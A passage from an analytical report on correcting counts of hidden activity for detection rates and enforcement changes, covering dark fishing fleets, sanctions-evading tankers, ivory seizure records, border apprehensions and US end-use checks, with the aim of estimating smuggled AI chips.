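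If the owners replaced half of the 40-meter vessels with 20-meter ones, the fleet would still have 100 vessels, but the radar would now detect 41 of them. An analyst who skipped the division would report a decline of 15 percent.

Length measurements from radar can also be wrong. A 20-meter boat that looks 40 meters long in the image counts as 1.8 vessels in the estimate when it should count as five. Kroodsma and colleagues modeled these length errors as well, and searched for the fleet most likely to have produced the detections. They estimated that the 88 unmatched detections in the Indian Ocean represented 172 vessels, with a 90% interval of plus or minus 30, and that the 14 in the Pacific represented 19.

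That makes 191 vessels. Dividing the 102 unmatched detections by the average detection rate of 74 percent would have given only 138. That average comes from vessels that broadcast, and the ones that didn't were harder to detect because more of them were small.

To test the method, the researchers used it to predict the number of broadcasting vessels from radar detections alone, and their predictions were off by 9 percent on average. This checks the statistics but not the larger assumption that vessels without AIS are as visible to radar as broadcasting vessels of the same length. If they were half as visible, the estimate of 172 would become 344. The researchers also had no measurements of sea state and assumed that its effects would average out over enough images. 24 images are probably too few for that, and the assumption would fail completely in a comparison between a calm season and a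 rough one.

### Counting per satellite pass

Finally, analysts correct for how often satellites imaged each area by dividing the number of detections by the number of passes. If one stretch of coast yields 120 detections in 60 passes and another yields 50 in 10, an average of two vessels was present along the first and five along the second.

Paolo and colleagues analyzed the whole Sentinel-1 archive for 2017 to 2021, which held 23.1 million vessel detections. To correct for uneven coverage, they split the sea into cells about 550 meters wide and divided the number of detections in each cell by the number of satellite passes over it. For trends, they used moving windows of 24 days and kept only the cells that had images in at least 70 of the 77 windows. Those cells contained 95 percent of the vessel activity. On average, about 63,300 vessels were present at any moment. Between 72 and 76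 percent of industrial fishing vessels were absent from public AIS data, compared with 21 to 30 percent of other vessels.

Those ranges are narrower than the real uncertainty because they reflect only doubt about which untracked vessels were fishing. The researchers left the correction for missed small vessels to future work. They believe the true untracked share is higher, because small vessels are less likely to carry AIS.

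The study is more convincing on change than on size, partly because the researchers adjusted for differences in the satellite images. The brightness statistics of Sentinel-1 images shifted several times and differed between the two satellites. The researchers therefore reset n for each satellite in each of five periods, so that the software would always detect 60 percent of broadcasting vessels between 15 and 20 meters long. For Sentinel-1A, n went from 14 in 2017 to 22 in 2020. If they had kept it at 14, the later images would have produced more detections, real and false, and fishing would have seemed to grow.

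The corrected data show that fishing activity fell by 12 percent at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, while transport and energy traffic stayed level. The standard error reflects ordinary variation over time and would not reveal a slow drift in the sensor's detection rate. If that rate slipped from 60 to 55 percent for small boats, their number would appear to fall by 8 percent. But there is no obvious reason why such a drift would coincide with the start of the pandemic.

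Dividing by passes avoids the diminishing returns that affect inspections, because a satellite can record the same ship on every pass, and each sighting counts toward the average. The result is the number of vessels present at a given moment, however, and the flow is a different quantity:

voyages per day = average number present ÷ days that each voyage spends in the area

If 20 ships are present on average and each stays 10 days, two arrive per day. If evasive detours lengthen each stay to 15 days, the average rises to 30 even though ships still arrive at the same rate.

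### Switched off or out of range

A ship's AIS signal can go missing because the crew turned off the transmitter or because no receiver could pick it up. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) separated the two by keeping only the gaps that poor reception was unlikely to explain.

The analysts first mapped reception across the oceans, measured as the number of messages that satellites received per vessel per day. They then discarded every gap in areas where that number was ten or fewer. They also discarded gaps within 50 nautical miles of shore, where signals interfere with one another and reception passes from land receivers to satellites, and gaps shorter than 12 hours, which could result from a temporary shortage of satellites overhead. Of the remaining gaps, they kept only those that followed at least 14 recorded positions in the previous 12 hours.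 If a ship's messages were received regularly and then stopped for at least 12 hours in the open ocean, the crew probably switched off the transmitter.

This left 55,368 suspected shutdowns by fishing vessels from 2017 to 2019, which hid between 3.2 and 6 percent of the vessels' time at sea. In a labeled test set, 86 percent of the gaps the rule flagged were deliberate. Combined with the rule's overall accuracy score, this implies that the rule caught only about half of the deliberate shutdowns in the test. If the real data resemble the test set, about 47,600 of the flagged gaps were deliberate, and the gaps considered included around 100,000 deliberate shutdowns in total.

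*Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* counted technical and deliberate gaps together and found that they hid 6 to 19 percent of fishing activity there from 2017 to 2022. The region and years differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but an analyst who assumed every gap was deliberate would risk a large overestimate.

The filters can distort trends. As companies launch more receivers, more of the ocean will pass the threshold of ten messages per day, so more gaps will qualify and the count of suspected shutdowns will rise even if crews behave as before. Analysts comparing years should use only the areas that had adequate reception in all of those years.

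Deliberately turning off a ship's tracking transponder isn't necessarily illegal. Welch and colleagues found clusters of shutdowns in waters where piracy is common and on rich fishing grounds, where crews have reason to hide from competitors. One of the four main hot spots was off Alaska, where the authorities were tracking the American trawlers through a separate system.

### Several sensors off North Korea

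In *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) counted the foreign fleet that fished in North Korean waters despite United Nations sanctions. No single sensor was enough, so they combined AIS, radar, optical images and a sensor that detects bright lights at night. These sensors have different blind spots. Clouds block optical images but not radar, and the night sensor detects boats that attract squid with powerful lamps, whether or not they broadcast AIS signals.

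They found more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018. They estimated that these vessels caught at least 164,000 metric tons of squid over the two years, worth more than $440 million. Both vessel counts are minimums, so the drop of about a fifth is evidence of a smaller fleet only if the sensors covered the area equally well in both years.

The combination made the count more complete, but only within the area that the researchers studied. Park and colleagues had looked at the waters east of North Korea, and the global map by Paolo and colleagues later showed that most of the undisclosed fishing took place west of the peninsula. Those western waters had the highest density of fishing vessels in the world from 2017 to 2019, about 40 per thousand square kilometers.

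Fishing then dropped sharply. Global Fishing Watch's *A 2020 Analysis*, a follow-up by the nonprofit that led the original work, attributed the decline in 2020 to the coronavirus and probably also to increased satellite monitoring. If that is right, the monitoring changed the amount of fishing it was measuring. An analyst who corrects for better detection would still get the right number of vessels, but would be wrong to conclude that the fleet had simply lost interest.

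### Tankers that evade sanctions

The oil tanker case is closest to the chip problem because the analyst wants to know about the cargo. *Charting the Uncharted* (Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses satellite AIS data on about 2,160 crude tankers a year to estimate how much crude oil "dark" tankers carried from sanctioned countries between 2017 and 2023.

The researchers gave each trip a suspicion score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A trip scored 1 if it started or ended at a port in a country already under sanctions. Other trips scored half a point for a suspicious gap in AIS signals and half a point for odd movements, such as detours or large changes in speed. Each year, a clustering program divided the fleet into two groups based on each tanker's average score, age, flag, operator size and share of trips on which it sat idle. The researchers labeled the more suspicious group "dark".

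The dark group averaged 555 tankers. To estimate how much oil they shipped, the researchers counted the trips from sanctioned countries and assumed that each tanker was full, which gave 9.3 million metric tons a month.

The rule for AIS gaps is more lenient than the one in the fishing study. A gap counts as prolonged if it is longer than 99 percent of the intervals between that ship's signals, which allows for ships that usually sail where reception is poor. But about 1 percent of intervals will count as prolonged even on an honest ship, and if reception worsens along one route, the prolonged gaps will be concentrated there. The researchers reduce this problem by checking where each gap occurred and whether the ship could have reached a sanctioned port during it.

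The clustering is also relative, so a program that must divide a fleet into two groups will do so even if no ship is evading anything. The dark share peaked at 29.7 percent in 2017, a year before the United States restored its oil sanctions on Iran, and fell to 23.7 percent by 2023. The researchers attribute the decline to new tankers joining the lawful fleet, slow scrapping of old ships and closer scrutiny. Satellite photographs confirm individual cases, such as a tanker called Roma that was loading crude at Iran's Kharg Island in August 2022 with its AIS off. Checking ships that the program flagged can expose false detections, but it can't show how many dark tankers the program missed.

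About 700 more crude tankers a year sent no AIS signals. Some were out of service and others were probably smuggling. The estimate leaves out all of them, so it may be too low, but it could also be too high if some of the tankers it counts were empty or half full. An earlier edition of *Charting the Uncharted* gave 7.8 million tons a month for the same seven years, so changes to the data or method raised the estimate by 19 percent.

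Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues describe the 9.3 million tons as nearly half of recorded seaborne crude exports and 7 percent of all recorded crude exports. By those figures, only about a seventh of crude exports go by sea, but they put the seaborne share at more than three-quarters. The seaborne record is apparently very incomplete, so 7 percent is the safer figure.

### Three breaks in coverage

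Sentinel-1B stopped working in December 2021, leaving only Sentinel-1A. The European Space Agency launched Sentinel-1C in December 2024 and Sentinel-1D in November 2025. Where the failure halved the number of passes, a raw count of detections would also have halved, then risen again once the new satellites began delivering images. An analyst could have mistaken this for a three-year lull in shipping.

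Dividing vessel counts by the number of satellite passes removes most of the error, but only if the satellites keep imaging the same area. Suppose one region holds 30 vessels and another holds 10, for an average of 20 per pass. If the remaining satellite stops imaging the busier region, the average drops to 10 even though no ship has moved. The new satellites will probably also need their own brightness settings, as the first two did.

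The second break came in November 2021, when access to AIS data from receivers on China's coast shrank after a new data law took effect. Within about three weeks, VesselsValue, a shipping-data company, counted nearly 90 percent fewer ships transmitting from Chinese waters. The ships were still there, and there was no sign that their crews had turned off their transmitters in large numbers.

Suppose radar shows 100 ships off a Chinese port, and shore stations and satellites together receive signals from 80 of them. If satellites alone receive signals from 40, losing the shore data raises the untracked share from 20 to 60 percent. Crowding makes satellite reception poor in these waters, so much of the tracking data had come from shore stations. Studies that used only satellite AIS, including those by Paolo and colleagues and by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, were less affected by the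 loss. Analysts can also use a satellite-only count to check whether crews are switching off their transmitters, because the count should fall if they are and stay level if only the shore data have been lost.

The third break came when a body of investigators was shut down. A United Nations Panel of Experts had documented breaches of the sanctions on North Korea since 2009, including transfers of oil between ships at sea. Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024, and the panel ceased work at the end of April. Any count of breaches based on its reports would have stopped too. In October 2024, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, so a count of oil transfers can't simply continue from one body's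 reports to the other's.

Analysts can correct for all of these breaks by reducing coverage in the better-covered period to match the worse one. For example, they can remove Sentinel-1B's images from the years before 2022 and recount with Sentinel-1A alone. They can also remove shore-based AIS data from before November 2021, and sanctions breaches that only the UN panel reported. This discards data and makes the estimates noisier, but it makes the periods comparable. It requires records of which sensor or organization made each detection.

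### What carries over to chips

Customs officers may find servers that are missing from the paperwork, just as radar finds ships that AIS doesn't show. The table lists the counterparts.

| Step at sea | Counterpart for chip shipments | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Match radar detections to AIS tracks | Match servers found in inspections to licenses and declarations | Outsiders rarely see serial numbers or declarations |
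| Learn detection rates from ships that broadcast | Learn them from declared or planted server shipments | Smugglers disguise theirs |
| Divide by the detection rate for each vessel length | Treat large and small consignments separately | Few known shipments in each class |
| Divide by satellite passes over a fixed area | Divide by inspections at a fixed set of ports | Agencies publish seizures more readily than fruitless searches |
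| Reduce all periods to the same coverage | Count only finds by offices and sources active throughout | The record must name who made each find |
| Infer the cargo from the ship's movements | None | The vehicle looks the same with or without the chips |

The second row is the weakest of those that have a counterpart. A fishing boat without AIS is roughly the same physical object as one with it, so detection rates for one can help estimate rates for the other. But a crate labeled "computer components" is meant to look different from a crate labeled as AI servers, so detection rates from honest shipments will be too high, as will rates from test crates that are too easy to find. Vessel length, which takes so much work in the fishing studies, would hardly matter for merchant shipping, because radar detects nearly every ship longer than 50 meters.

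The method in the last row does not work at all for chips. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues could convert voyages into tons because a crude tanker carries one product and usually sails full. They excluded tankers carrying refined products because the varied cargoes would have made the volumes too uncertain. A container ship carries thousands of boxes for hundreds of customers. The 72 servers from Kuala Lumpur would weigh around ten tons if they were typical eight-chip machines, too little to visibly change how deep a large container ship sits in the water.

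Chip smugglers also have little reason to use dark ships. Tankers hide because being seen at an Iranian oil terminal would give them away. A crate of servers can travel on a scheduled ship or flight that broadcasts its position the whole way, with a crew that knows nothing about the crate. An analyst could therefore infer almost nothing about chip smuggling from an increase in AIS gaps on the route from Malaysia to China, or from an unbroken record of every voyage.

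## How are seizure records corrected when enforcement changes?

Customs and police forces rarely publish their searches that find nothing, so anyone who studies seizures has to infer enforcement from indirect evidence. The most developed attempt concerns ivory. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, asks member countries to report every seizure of illegal ivory within 90 days. The conservation group TRAFFIC keeps the reports in a database called the Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS). *Dissecting the Illegal Ivory Trade* (Underwood, Burn and Milliken, 2013) used more than 11,000 of these records, from 1996 to 2011, to estimate how the illegal trade had changed.

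### Two unknown rates

A shipment of ivory enters the database only if somebody seizes it and somebody then reports the seizure. Underwood and colleagues call the share of illegal transactions that a country seizes its seizure rate, and the share of those seizures that reaches the database its reporting rate. The two rates multiplied together give the detection probability:

expected records = illegal transactions × seizure rate × reporting rate

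The researchers kept the seizure and reporting rates separate because different agencies determine them. Police and customs officers make the seizures, while a national CITES office is supposed to report them. Suppose country A seizes 20 percent of its illegal transactions and reports 90 percent of its seizures, so 18 percent of its illegal transactions reach the database. Country B seizes 10 percent and reports 20 percent, so only 2 percent do. If A has 27 records and B has 4, A had 150 illegal transactions and B had 200.

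Nobody knows either rate for any real country. Data on budgets, staff and training would be a good guide to enforcement, but the researchers couldn't get them consistently for the 68 countries in the study. They tested 14 proxies instead, including corruption scores, income per person and the strength of wildlife laws, and kept four.

| Proxy | How the researchers measured it | Rate it predicts |
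|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement ratio | Of all the seizures that involved a country in the previous year, the share that the country made itself | Seizure |
| Rule of law | A World Bank governance score | Seizure |
| CITES reporting score | Annual reports submitted, divided by years of CITES membership | Reporting |
| Data collection score | Share of a country's records that came from automatic reporting, a reminder or a visit by database staff | Reporting |

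The law enforcement ratio works because many ivory seizure records list the countries that a shipment passed through or was heading for. Suppose a country makes 30 seizures and is listed in 70 made by other countries. Its ratio is 30 out of 100, or 30 percent. If the trade through it doubles and enforcement stays the same everywhere, the counts become 60 and 140, and the ratio is still 30 percent. If the country doubles its own seizures while the trade stays level, the counts become 60 and about 70, and the ratio rises to 46 percent. The ratio therefore responds to enforcement and is largely unaffected by trade volume. But it misleads when enforcement changes elsewhere, because if the other countries double their seizures, the ratio falls to 18 percent, and an analyst would wrongly infer that the first country had become lax and that more ivory was getting through.

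### From records to a trend

The researchers first sorted the seizures by country, year and type of ivory. They divided raw tusks and carved ivory into three weight classes each, making six types. Fewer than half of the records included a weight, so they estimated the missing weights, mostly from the number of pieces, and used these estimates only to choose a weight class.

The equation above gives the expected number of records for each combination of country, year and type. The actual number varies around it according to a negative binomial distribution, which allows more scatter than a Poisson distribution. The researchers tried a Poisson distribution first, but it fitted badly.

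They then described each part of the equation. The number of transactions follows a smooth curve over the 16 years. Each country has its own starting level and its own straight-line trend, but all countries share the same bends in the curve. For the seizure rate, the model adds up a country's two proxies, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the sum x into a rate with the logistic function:

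rate = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The result always lies between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a rate of 50 percent, and a sum of −2 gives 12 percent. The reporting rate is calculated the same way from the other two proxies.

The analyst still has to estimate the weights and the curves. In a Bayesian model, the analyst starts with a range of possible values and gives more credence to those that make the observed records likely. Underwood and colleagues started with deliberately wide ranges and had a computer draw many plausible combinations of values. Each combination implies a number of transactions for every country and year, and the spread among these numbers shows how uncertain the estimate is. The researchers then added up the transactions for all countries and scaled the yearly totals so that 1998 equals 100.

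By 2011 the index had roughly tripled, and more than half of that growth came after 2007. The estimates for 2010 and 2011 are less certain because some countries hadn't yet sent all their records. The rise agrees with separate field evidence that poachers were killing more elephants.

The index gives relative trends, not totals, because the records would be the same if every seizure rate were half as high and every country had twice as many transactions. Countries A and B in the example above could have had 300 and 400 transactions, and the model can estimate only the ratio between the two numbers. Underwood and colleagues say they can't deduce how much ivory was in circulation.

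The fitted model also reproduced the reported seizures. But a model that attributed more of the change to enforcement and less to trade might have reproduced them too, so the result depends on how good the proxies are.

### Cameroon, the United States and the value of paperwork

Cameroon reported far fewer small seizures of raw ivory than the United States, but comparing only the counts would understate its part in the trade. American reports reached the database automatically and routinely, while most of Cameroon's came from nongovernmental organizations because its CITES office reported only in 2004. Cameroon's estimated seizure rate was also low. After adjusting for reporting and seizure rates, the researchers estimated that the two countries had similar numbers of transactions from 1996 to 1998, and that Cameroon had more in every later year, by a growing margin.

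The reversal is plausible, since Cameroon's port of Douala was already known as an exit point for ivory. The size of the reversal is less certain. The model uses the rule of law only to predict how much of the trade officers seize, but smugglers may also prefer countries where the rule of law is weak. If they do, more ivory would pass through those countries, which would raise their seizure counts and partly offset the effect of weak enforcement. The model would then underestimate that effect, and Cameroon's true share of the trade could be even larger than estimated.

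Of the four proxies, the data collection score had the greatest effect. A seizure that nobody reports adds nothing to the database, however good the police are, and reporting can change very quickly. When database staff visited a country and went through its files, they added seizures that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Governance scores usually change slowly, so they are more useful for comparing countries than for correcting a sudden jump. A list of chip smuggling cases should likewise grow if its compiler starts telephoning customs offices each month.

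### Revisions and criticism

CITES later commissioned an independent review of the database. Ponziani (2021), in *Review of the Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS)*, judged the statistical methods robust and found no similar model for any other illegal wildlife trade. He also found that TRAFFIC had changed its proxies. It used the rule-of-law score for its report to the 2013 CITES conference, but by the 2019 conference it estimated the two rates only from ETIS and CITES records. Ponziani recommended testing more proxies, and two statisticians who had examined the method informally in 2019 also encouraged alternatives. New proxies can alter the estimates for both past and recent years, so an analyst shouldn't join indices from different editions.

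A more basic problem is that countries have a reason to withhold data. CITES uses the results to decide which countries must draw up a national plan against ivory trafficking, and Ponziani observed that this gives governments no incentive to report on time, or at all. A country where the trade is growing has the most to lose from reporting it, and the adjustment would correct for its missing reports only if the proxies changed too. Ponziani also asked why the trends use adjusted data when the categories in the oversight process use unadjusted data, which can penalize a country for reporting well. The database is still the foundation for choosing countries, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2025), a campaign group, which notes that the database's latest conference report flagged China and the United Arab Emirates.

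Some governments had also left out domestic seizures because they mistakenly thought the database covered only international trade. CITES (2020) reported that several key countries had sent no data at all for 2018 and 2019 by the July deadline. TRAFFIC and its advisers postponed the trend estimate and published only unadjusted summaries, which was probably wise, since the missing reports could easily have led a model to show a false decline in trade.

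### People caught more than once

Border agents have an advantage over ivory inspectors, because they can recognize a person they have caught before. The Cato Institute describes the "repeated trials" method that follows from this. A migrant tries to cross, and agents either catch the migrant and send him or her back or miss the crossing. If everyone who is sent back tries again, with the same chance p of being caught, then the share of apprehensions that lead to another apprehension equals p. The number who eventually get through is:

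successful entries = apprehensions × (1 − p) / p

Suppose 1,000 migrants set out and agents catch 40 percent of attempts. Agents make 400 apprehensions on the first attempts, 160 on the second, 64 on the third and so on, for a total of about 667. The formula gives 667 × 0.6 / 0.4, or about 1,000.

The method overestimates successful entries when some migrants give up after being caught. If half of those sent back go home for good, agents will make 500 apprehensions and 750 migrants will get through. Only 20 percent of apprehensions now lead to another one. An analyst who takes 20 percent as the chance of being caught will estimate 2,000 successful entries, nearly three times the true number. Tougher penalties that persuade more migrants to give up would therefore make enforcement appear much less effective.

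US policy made this a practical concern. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed a Border Patrol program in which each sector ranked up to eight penalties by how well they reduced repeat crossings. To correct for people who give up, the analyst can divide the repeat rate by the share who try again. In the example, dividing 20 percent by one half gives the true 40 percent. Surveys of migrants can supply that share. Since the early 1990s, researchers have used one such survey, the Mexican Migration Project, to estimate the chance of apprehension.

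The National Academies' *Administrative Data on Undocumented Migration Across U.S. Borders* concluded that agency records alone can't give a reliable estimate of how many people enter, and that the assumptions behind repeated trials are strong and hard to test. The Department of Homeland Security publishes estimates anyway. According to the Center for Immigration Studies, a 2017 report covered six measures, including the apprehension rate, the deterrence rate and the total inflow. GAO's *Border Security Metrics* describes the department's statistical model for unlawful entries and a separate one for deterrence. By May 2026, the department had carried out two of the eight improvements GAO had recommended since 2019. One was to disclose how sensitive the model is to its main assumptions.

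Another of the six measures, known got-aways, counts people whom agents detect but don't catch, so it depends directly on surveillance. Suppose 1,000 people cross, agents catch 500, and cameras record 100 of the other 500. The agency knows of 600 crossings and calculates that it stopped 83 percent of them. New cameras then raise the number of recorded escapes from 100 to 300. The same 500 arrests are now 63 percent of 800 known crossings, so illegal entry seems to have grown by a third and enforcement seems to have weakened, even though only the camera coverage changed. An analyst could avoid this error by comparing only the stretches of border where the cameras stayed the same.

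These methods only partly apply to chips. A seized server can't be sent again, and a smuggler who tries again usually does so under a new company name, so investigators would have to trace the owners to tell how often they had caught the same people. The counterpart to known got-aways is shipments that investigators learn about only after the chips have reached China.

### When smugglers change routes

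Enforcement can also shift shipments from one route to another. Suppose two routes carry 100 shipments each, and officers detect 40 percent on the first and 10 percent on the second. They then raise coverage of the first route to 80 percent, and half of its traffic moves to the second.

| | First route | Second route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments before | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Detected before | 40 (40%) | 10 (10%) | 50 |
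| Shipments after | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Detected after | 40 (80%) | 15 (10%) | 55 |

Detections rise from 50 to 55 after the change, with 40 on a route where 80 percent of shipments are detected and 15 on a route where 10 percent are. Correcting each route separately gives 40 / 0.8 + 15 / 0.1 = 200 shipments, which is the true number. An analyst might instead divide all 55 detections by the average of the two rates, 45 percent, and estimate 122 shipments. Since the same method correctly gave 200 before the change, smuggling would seem to have fallen by 39 percent. The plain average is wrong because three-quarters of the shipments now use the poorly watched route, so only 27.5 percent of all shipments are detected.

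This correction is noisier than it looks, because chance alone could easily produce anything from 8 to 22 detections on the second route, which would correspond to 80 to 220 shipments. Extra spending on the first route has made that half of the estimate very precise, and most of the uncertainty comes from the second route, which received no extra money.

The correction also fails if the traffic moves to a third route that nobody watches. Officers would then detect 40 shipments on the first route and 10 on the second, and the corrected total would be 150. The figures would be the same if the smugglers had stopped those shipments instead of moving them. The analyst can't distinguish the two outcomes from seizure records alone, and needs evidence from farther along the supply chain, such as prices or stocks in the destination country.

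Studies of cocaine suggest displacement can be large. Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*, simulated traffickers in Central America choosing new routes in response to interdiction, and interdiction forces responding in turn. More interdiction spread the traffickers into new areas, and the drugs continued north. The researchers conclude that interdiction is why trafficking is so widespread and hard to eradicate. They report that the simulated movements were realistic in place and timing, which makes the mechanism credible. But a simulation of cocaine can't show what share of chip traffic would move after a crackdown in, say, Malaysia. Chip smugglers need a supply of servers and buyers who look legitimate, which may be harder to replace than a landing strip.

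The ivory model can follow a shift between countries because it estimates rates for each one, but it covers only countries with enough records. Underwood and colleagues left out 28 countries that had reported few seizures and rarely appeared in other countries' seizures, so a new route through one of them would have gone unnoticed at first. They also found that small shipments of raw ivory dropped sharply in 2011 while larger ones increased, perhaps because traffickers had begun combining tusks into larger consignments. If chip smugglers did the same, the number of shipments could fall while the number of chips rose.

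### What the United States records about its own checks

For chips, the closest thing to a log of enforcement effort is the Bureau of Industry and Security's record of end-use checks. Officials visit the site before or after a shipment and rate the result. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying with the rules, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of diversion or another violation. "Unverified" means the official couldn't finish the check, for example because the buyer refused to cooperate or no longer had an office.

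The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 reports 1,840 checks in 73 countries, nearly all of them after shipment. The findings of a House bill on congress.wiki give over 1,400 checks in 60 countries for 2024. The increase may be closer to 16 percent than to the almost one third these totals imply, because the 2024 figure covers only checks by the bureau's export control officers abroad, who carried out about 88 percent of the 2025 total. Neither source gives the number of failed checks or the number that involved chips.

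The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts to Combat* (2026) gives better figures for China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment checks | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
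| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

The number of checks almost quadrupled between 2022 and 2023, so the number of violations found would probably have risen steeply even if buyers' behavior had not changed. The export figures cover all products, most of which need no check, so the last column is useful for comparing years but of little use for estimating a smuggler's risk of being caught.

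Even this log is imperfect. The auditors found that 23 of the 642 checks never took place. Another 76 were still open past their deadlines in the bureau's system, half of them for more than a year. Staff had not opened an investigation after five of these checks, and had not put Chinese companies on a watch list after 13. A violation can therefore be on file for a long time before it appears in any count of cases.

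The checks are not random either. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and* (2026) describes how eight specialists searched millions of shipping records, largely by hand, for exports that looked risky. One reviewed the past 12 months of transactions and another went back five years. Most did not say they used the bureau's targeting guidelines, and one was unfamiliar with them. None recorded the analysis behind their choices.

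Checks related to Russia and Belarus show how changes in enforcement can affect a trend. The number of unfavorable checks rose 18-fold, from 2 of 174 in fiscal year 2022 to 36 of 502 in 2023. As a share of all checks, they rose about sixfold, from 1.1 to 7.2 percent, which is too large an increase to be chance. It may mean that more buyers were diverting goods to Russia, or that the specialists had become better at picking suspicious ones. When unverified checks are also counted, the share rose only from 18 to 20 percent. The bureau cited this combined figure of almost 20 percent as proof that its checks were effective, but it reflects how the specialists chose the checks at least as much.

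Targeted checks can still support an estimate if the agency records how it chose them. Suppose officials class 1,000 exports as high-risk and 9,000 as low-risk. They check 100 of the first group and find 10 diversions, then check 90 of the second and find one. Scaling up each group separately gives 100 diversions in each, or 200 in all. An analyst who knew only that 190 checks had found 11 diversions would apply that rate to all 10,000 exports and estimate 579. Scaling up by group requires officials to choose exports at random within each group. The single low-risk diversion also accounts for half of the estimate, so finding a second would have raised the total to 300.

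The inspector general wants the bureau to target risky shipments more systematically and to document its reasons. Better targeting should catch more violations, but the documentation, along with a small share of randomly chosen checks, is more useful for estimating the flow of covert shipments.

Publishing the outcomes is possible, since the State Department reports results from its separate checks on arms exports. Fewer than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavorable, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Since August 2025, a law has also required the Commerce Department to send Congress annual reports that include end-use check results. These reports concern companies on two official lists of restricted buyers, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025), so they would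 miss a newly founded front company, which would be on neither list.

### What a model for chips would need

Using the ivory method for chips would first require far more cases. The ivory data cover 68 countries over 16 years, with about 11 records for each country and year. Epoch AI's list of alleged chip diversions has twelve cases. With so few cases, a model that gave each country its own level and trend would mostly fit noise. The Bureau of Industry and Security made 232 seizures and 705 detentions of goods in fiscal year 2025, which might be enough to model controlled exports in general, but its annual report doesn't break them down by product or destination.

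The data would be weakest for the most recent years. The bureau opened 290 cases on exports to Russia and Belarus in the two years that the inspector general examined, and only seven had closed, because an investigation generally takes four to five years. Anyone estimating chip shipments would have to allow for this delay.

Some of the proxies have obvious counterparts for chips. An analyst could calculate a law enforcement ratio for Malaysia by dividing the number of its own seizures by the total of those seizures and the foreign cases that mention it. Malaysian customs officers announced two airport seizures in 2026, and at least two of the American prosecutions described earlier involve supposed Malaysian customers or freight forwarders. That makes the ratio 50 percent, if one ignores the dates. One more indictment in the United States would lower it to 40 percent, so the ratio will be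 useless until there are many more records.

Staff numbers are easier to obtain but too broad. The bureau's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, but much of the recent money went to controls on Russia and to a new office for the security of communications technology. An analyst who used total staff as a proxy would overestimate the increase in effort devoted to chips and so underestimate any growth in smuggling. Hours spent on chip cases, or end-use checks on chip buyers in each country, would be much better proxies.

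The model would also need a record of how each case became public. Some customs services announce a seizure within days, while others may say nothing until a court case or news report reveals it. For every entry, the compiler should note whether it came from an official statement, a court file, a journalist or a direct request, and when they began searching each source. The ivory results suggest that this record could matter more than any measure of policing.

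Finally, the curve would have to allow for sudden changes. Underwood and colleagues assumed that trade rises and falls smoothly, which is reasonable over 16 years. Chip rules have changed several times in four years, each time on a known date. A smooth curve would spread a new rule's effect into the months before the rule existed.

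## What detection rates do the estimates of smuggled AI chips assume?

Analysts know of about a dozen chip smuggling cases, far too few for a model like the ivory one, so they have to assume how much goes unseen. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated how many chips smugglers moved in 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended their figure through 2025. Epoch AI combined its list of alleged diversions with a model of the resale market inside China.

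| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 2024 | Through 2025 | Through 2025 |
| Unit | Chips | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents |
| Median | About 140,000 | 452,000 | 660,000 |
| 90% interval | About 17,000 to 780,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Stated detection rate | None | None | Median about 25 percent |

Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. To account for undetected smuggling, the other two estimates use other inputs, mainly the number of chips each smuggler sells.

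### Vendors multiplied by sales

Grunewald and Fist modeled the two smuggling routes described earlier, small purchases through shell companies and bulk purchases by cloud companies acting as fronts. Vendors in China resell the chips that the shell companies buy, so the calculation for this vendor route is simple:

chips per year = number of vendors × chips sold per vendor per year

The researchers estimated, with 90 percent confidence, that there were between 38 and 150 vendors. The *Wall Street Journal* had found about 70, and the researchers found roughly as many in their own search of three Chinese online platforms. They allowed for the true number to be half or double that. Some advertisers may have no chips or may run several storefronts, while the biggest sellers may not advertise at all. The newspaper had verified only 25 of its 70 vendors, which is below the range's lower bound of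 38.

They assumed that each vendor sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips per month, or 204 to 12,000 per year. The lower limit is about the average they calculated from news reports. They set the upper limit much higher because reporters had described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because larger operations may have escaped notice.

A rough calculation comes close to the published result. If both ranges are lognormal, the true value is as likely to be less than half the middle value as more than double it. The middle values are then about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, which gives 118,000 chips a year. If the sales range is a 95% interval, as Epoch AI treats it, the 90% interval for the total runs from about 19,000 to 750,000. Most of that width comes from sales per vendor, where the upper limit is 59 times the lower one, compared with four times for the number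 of vendors.

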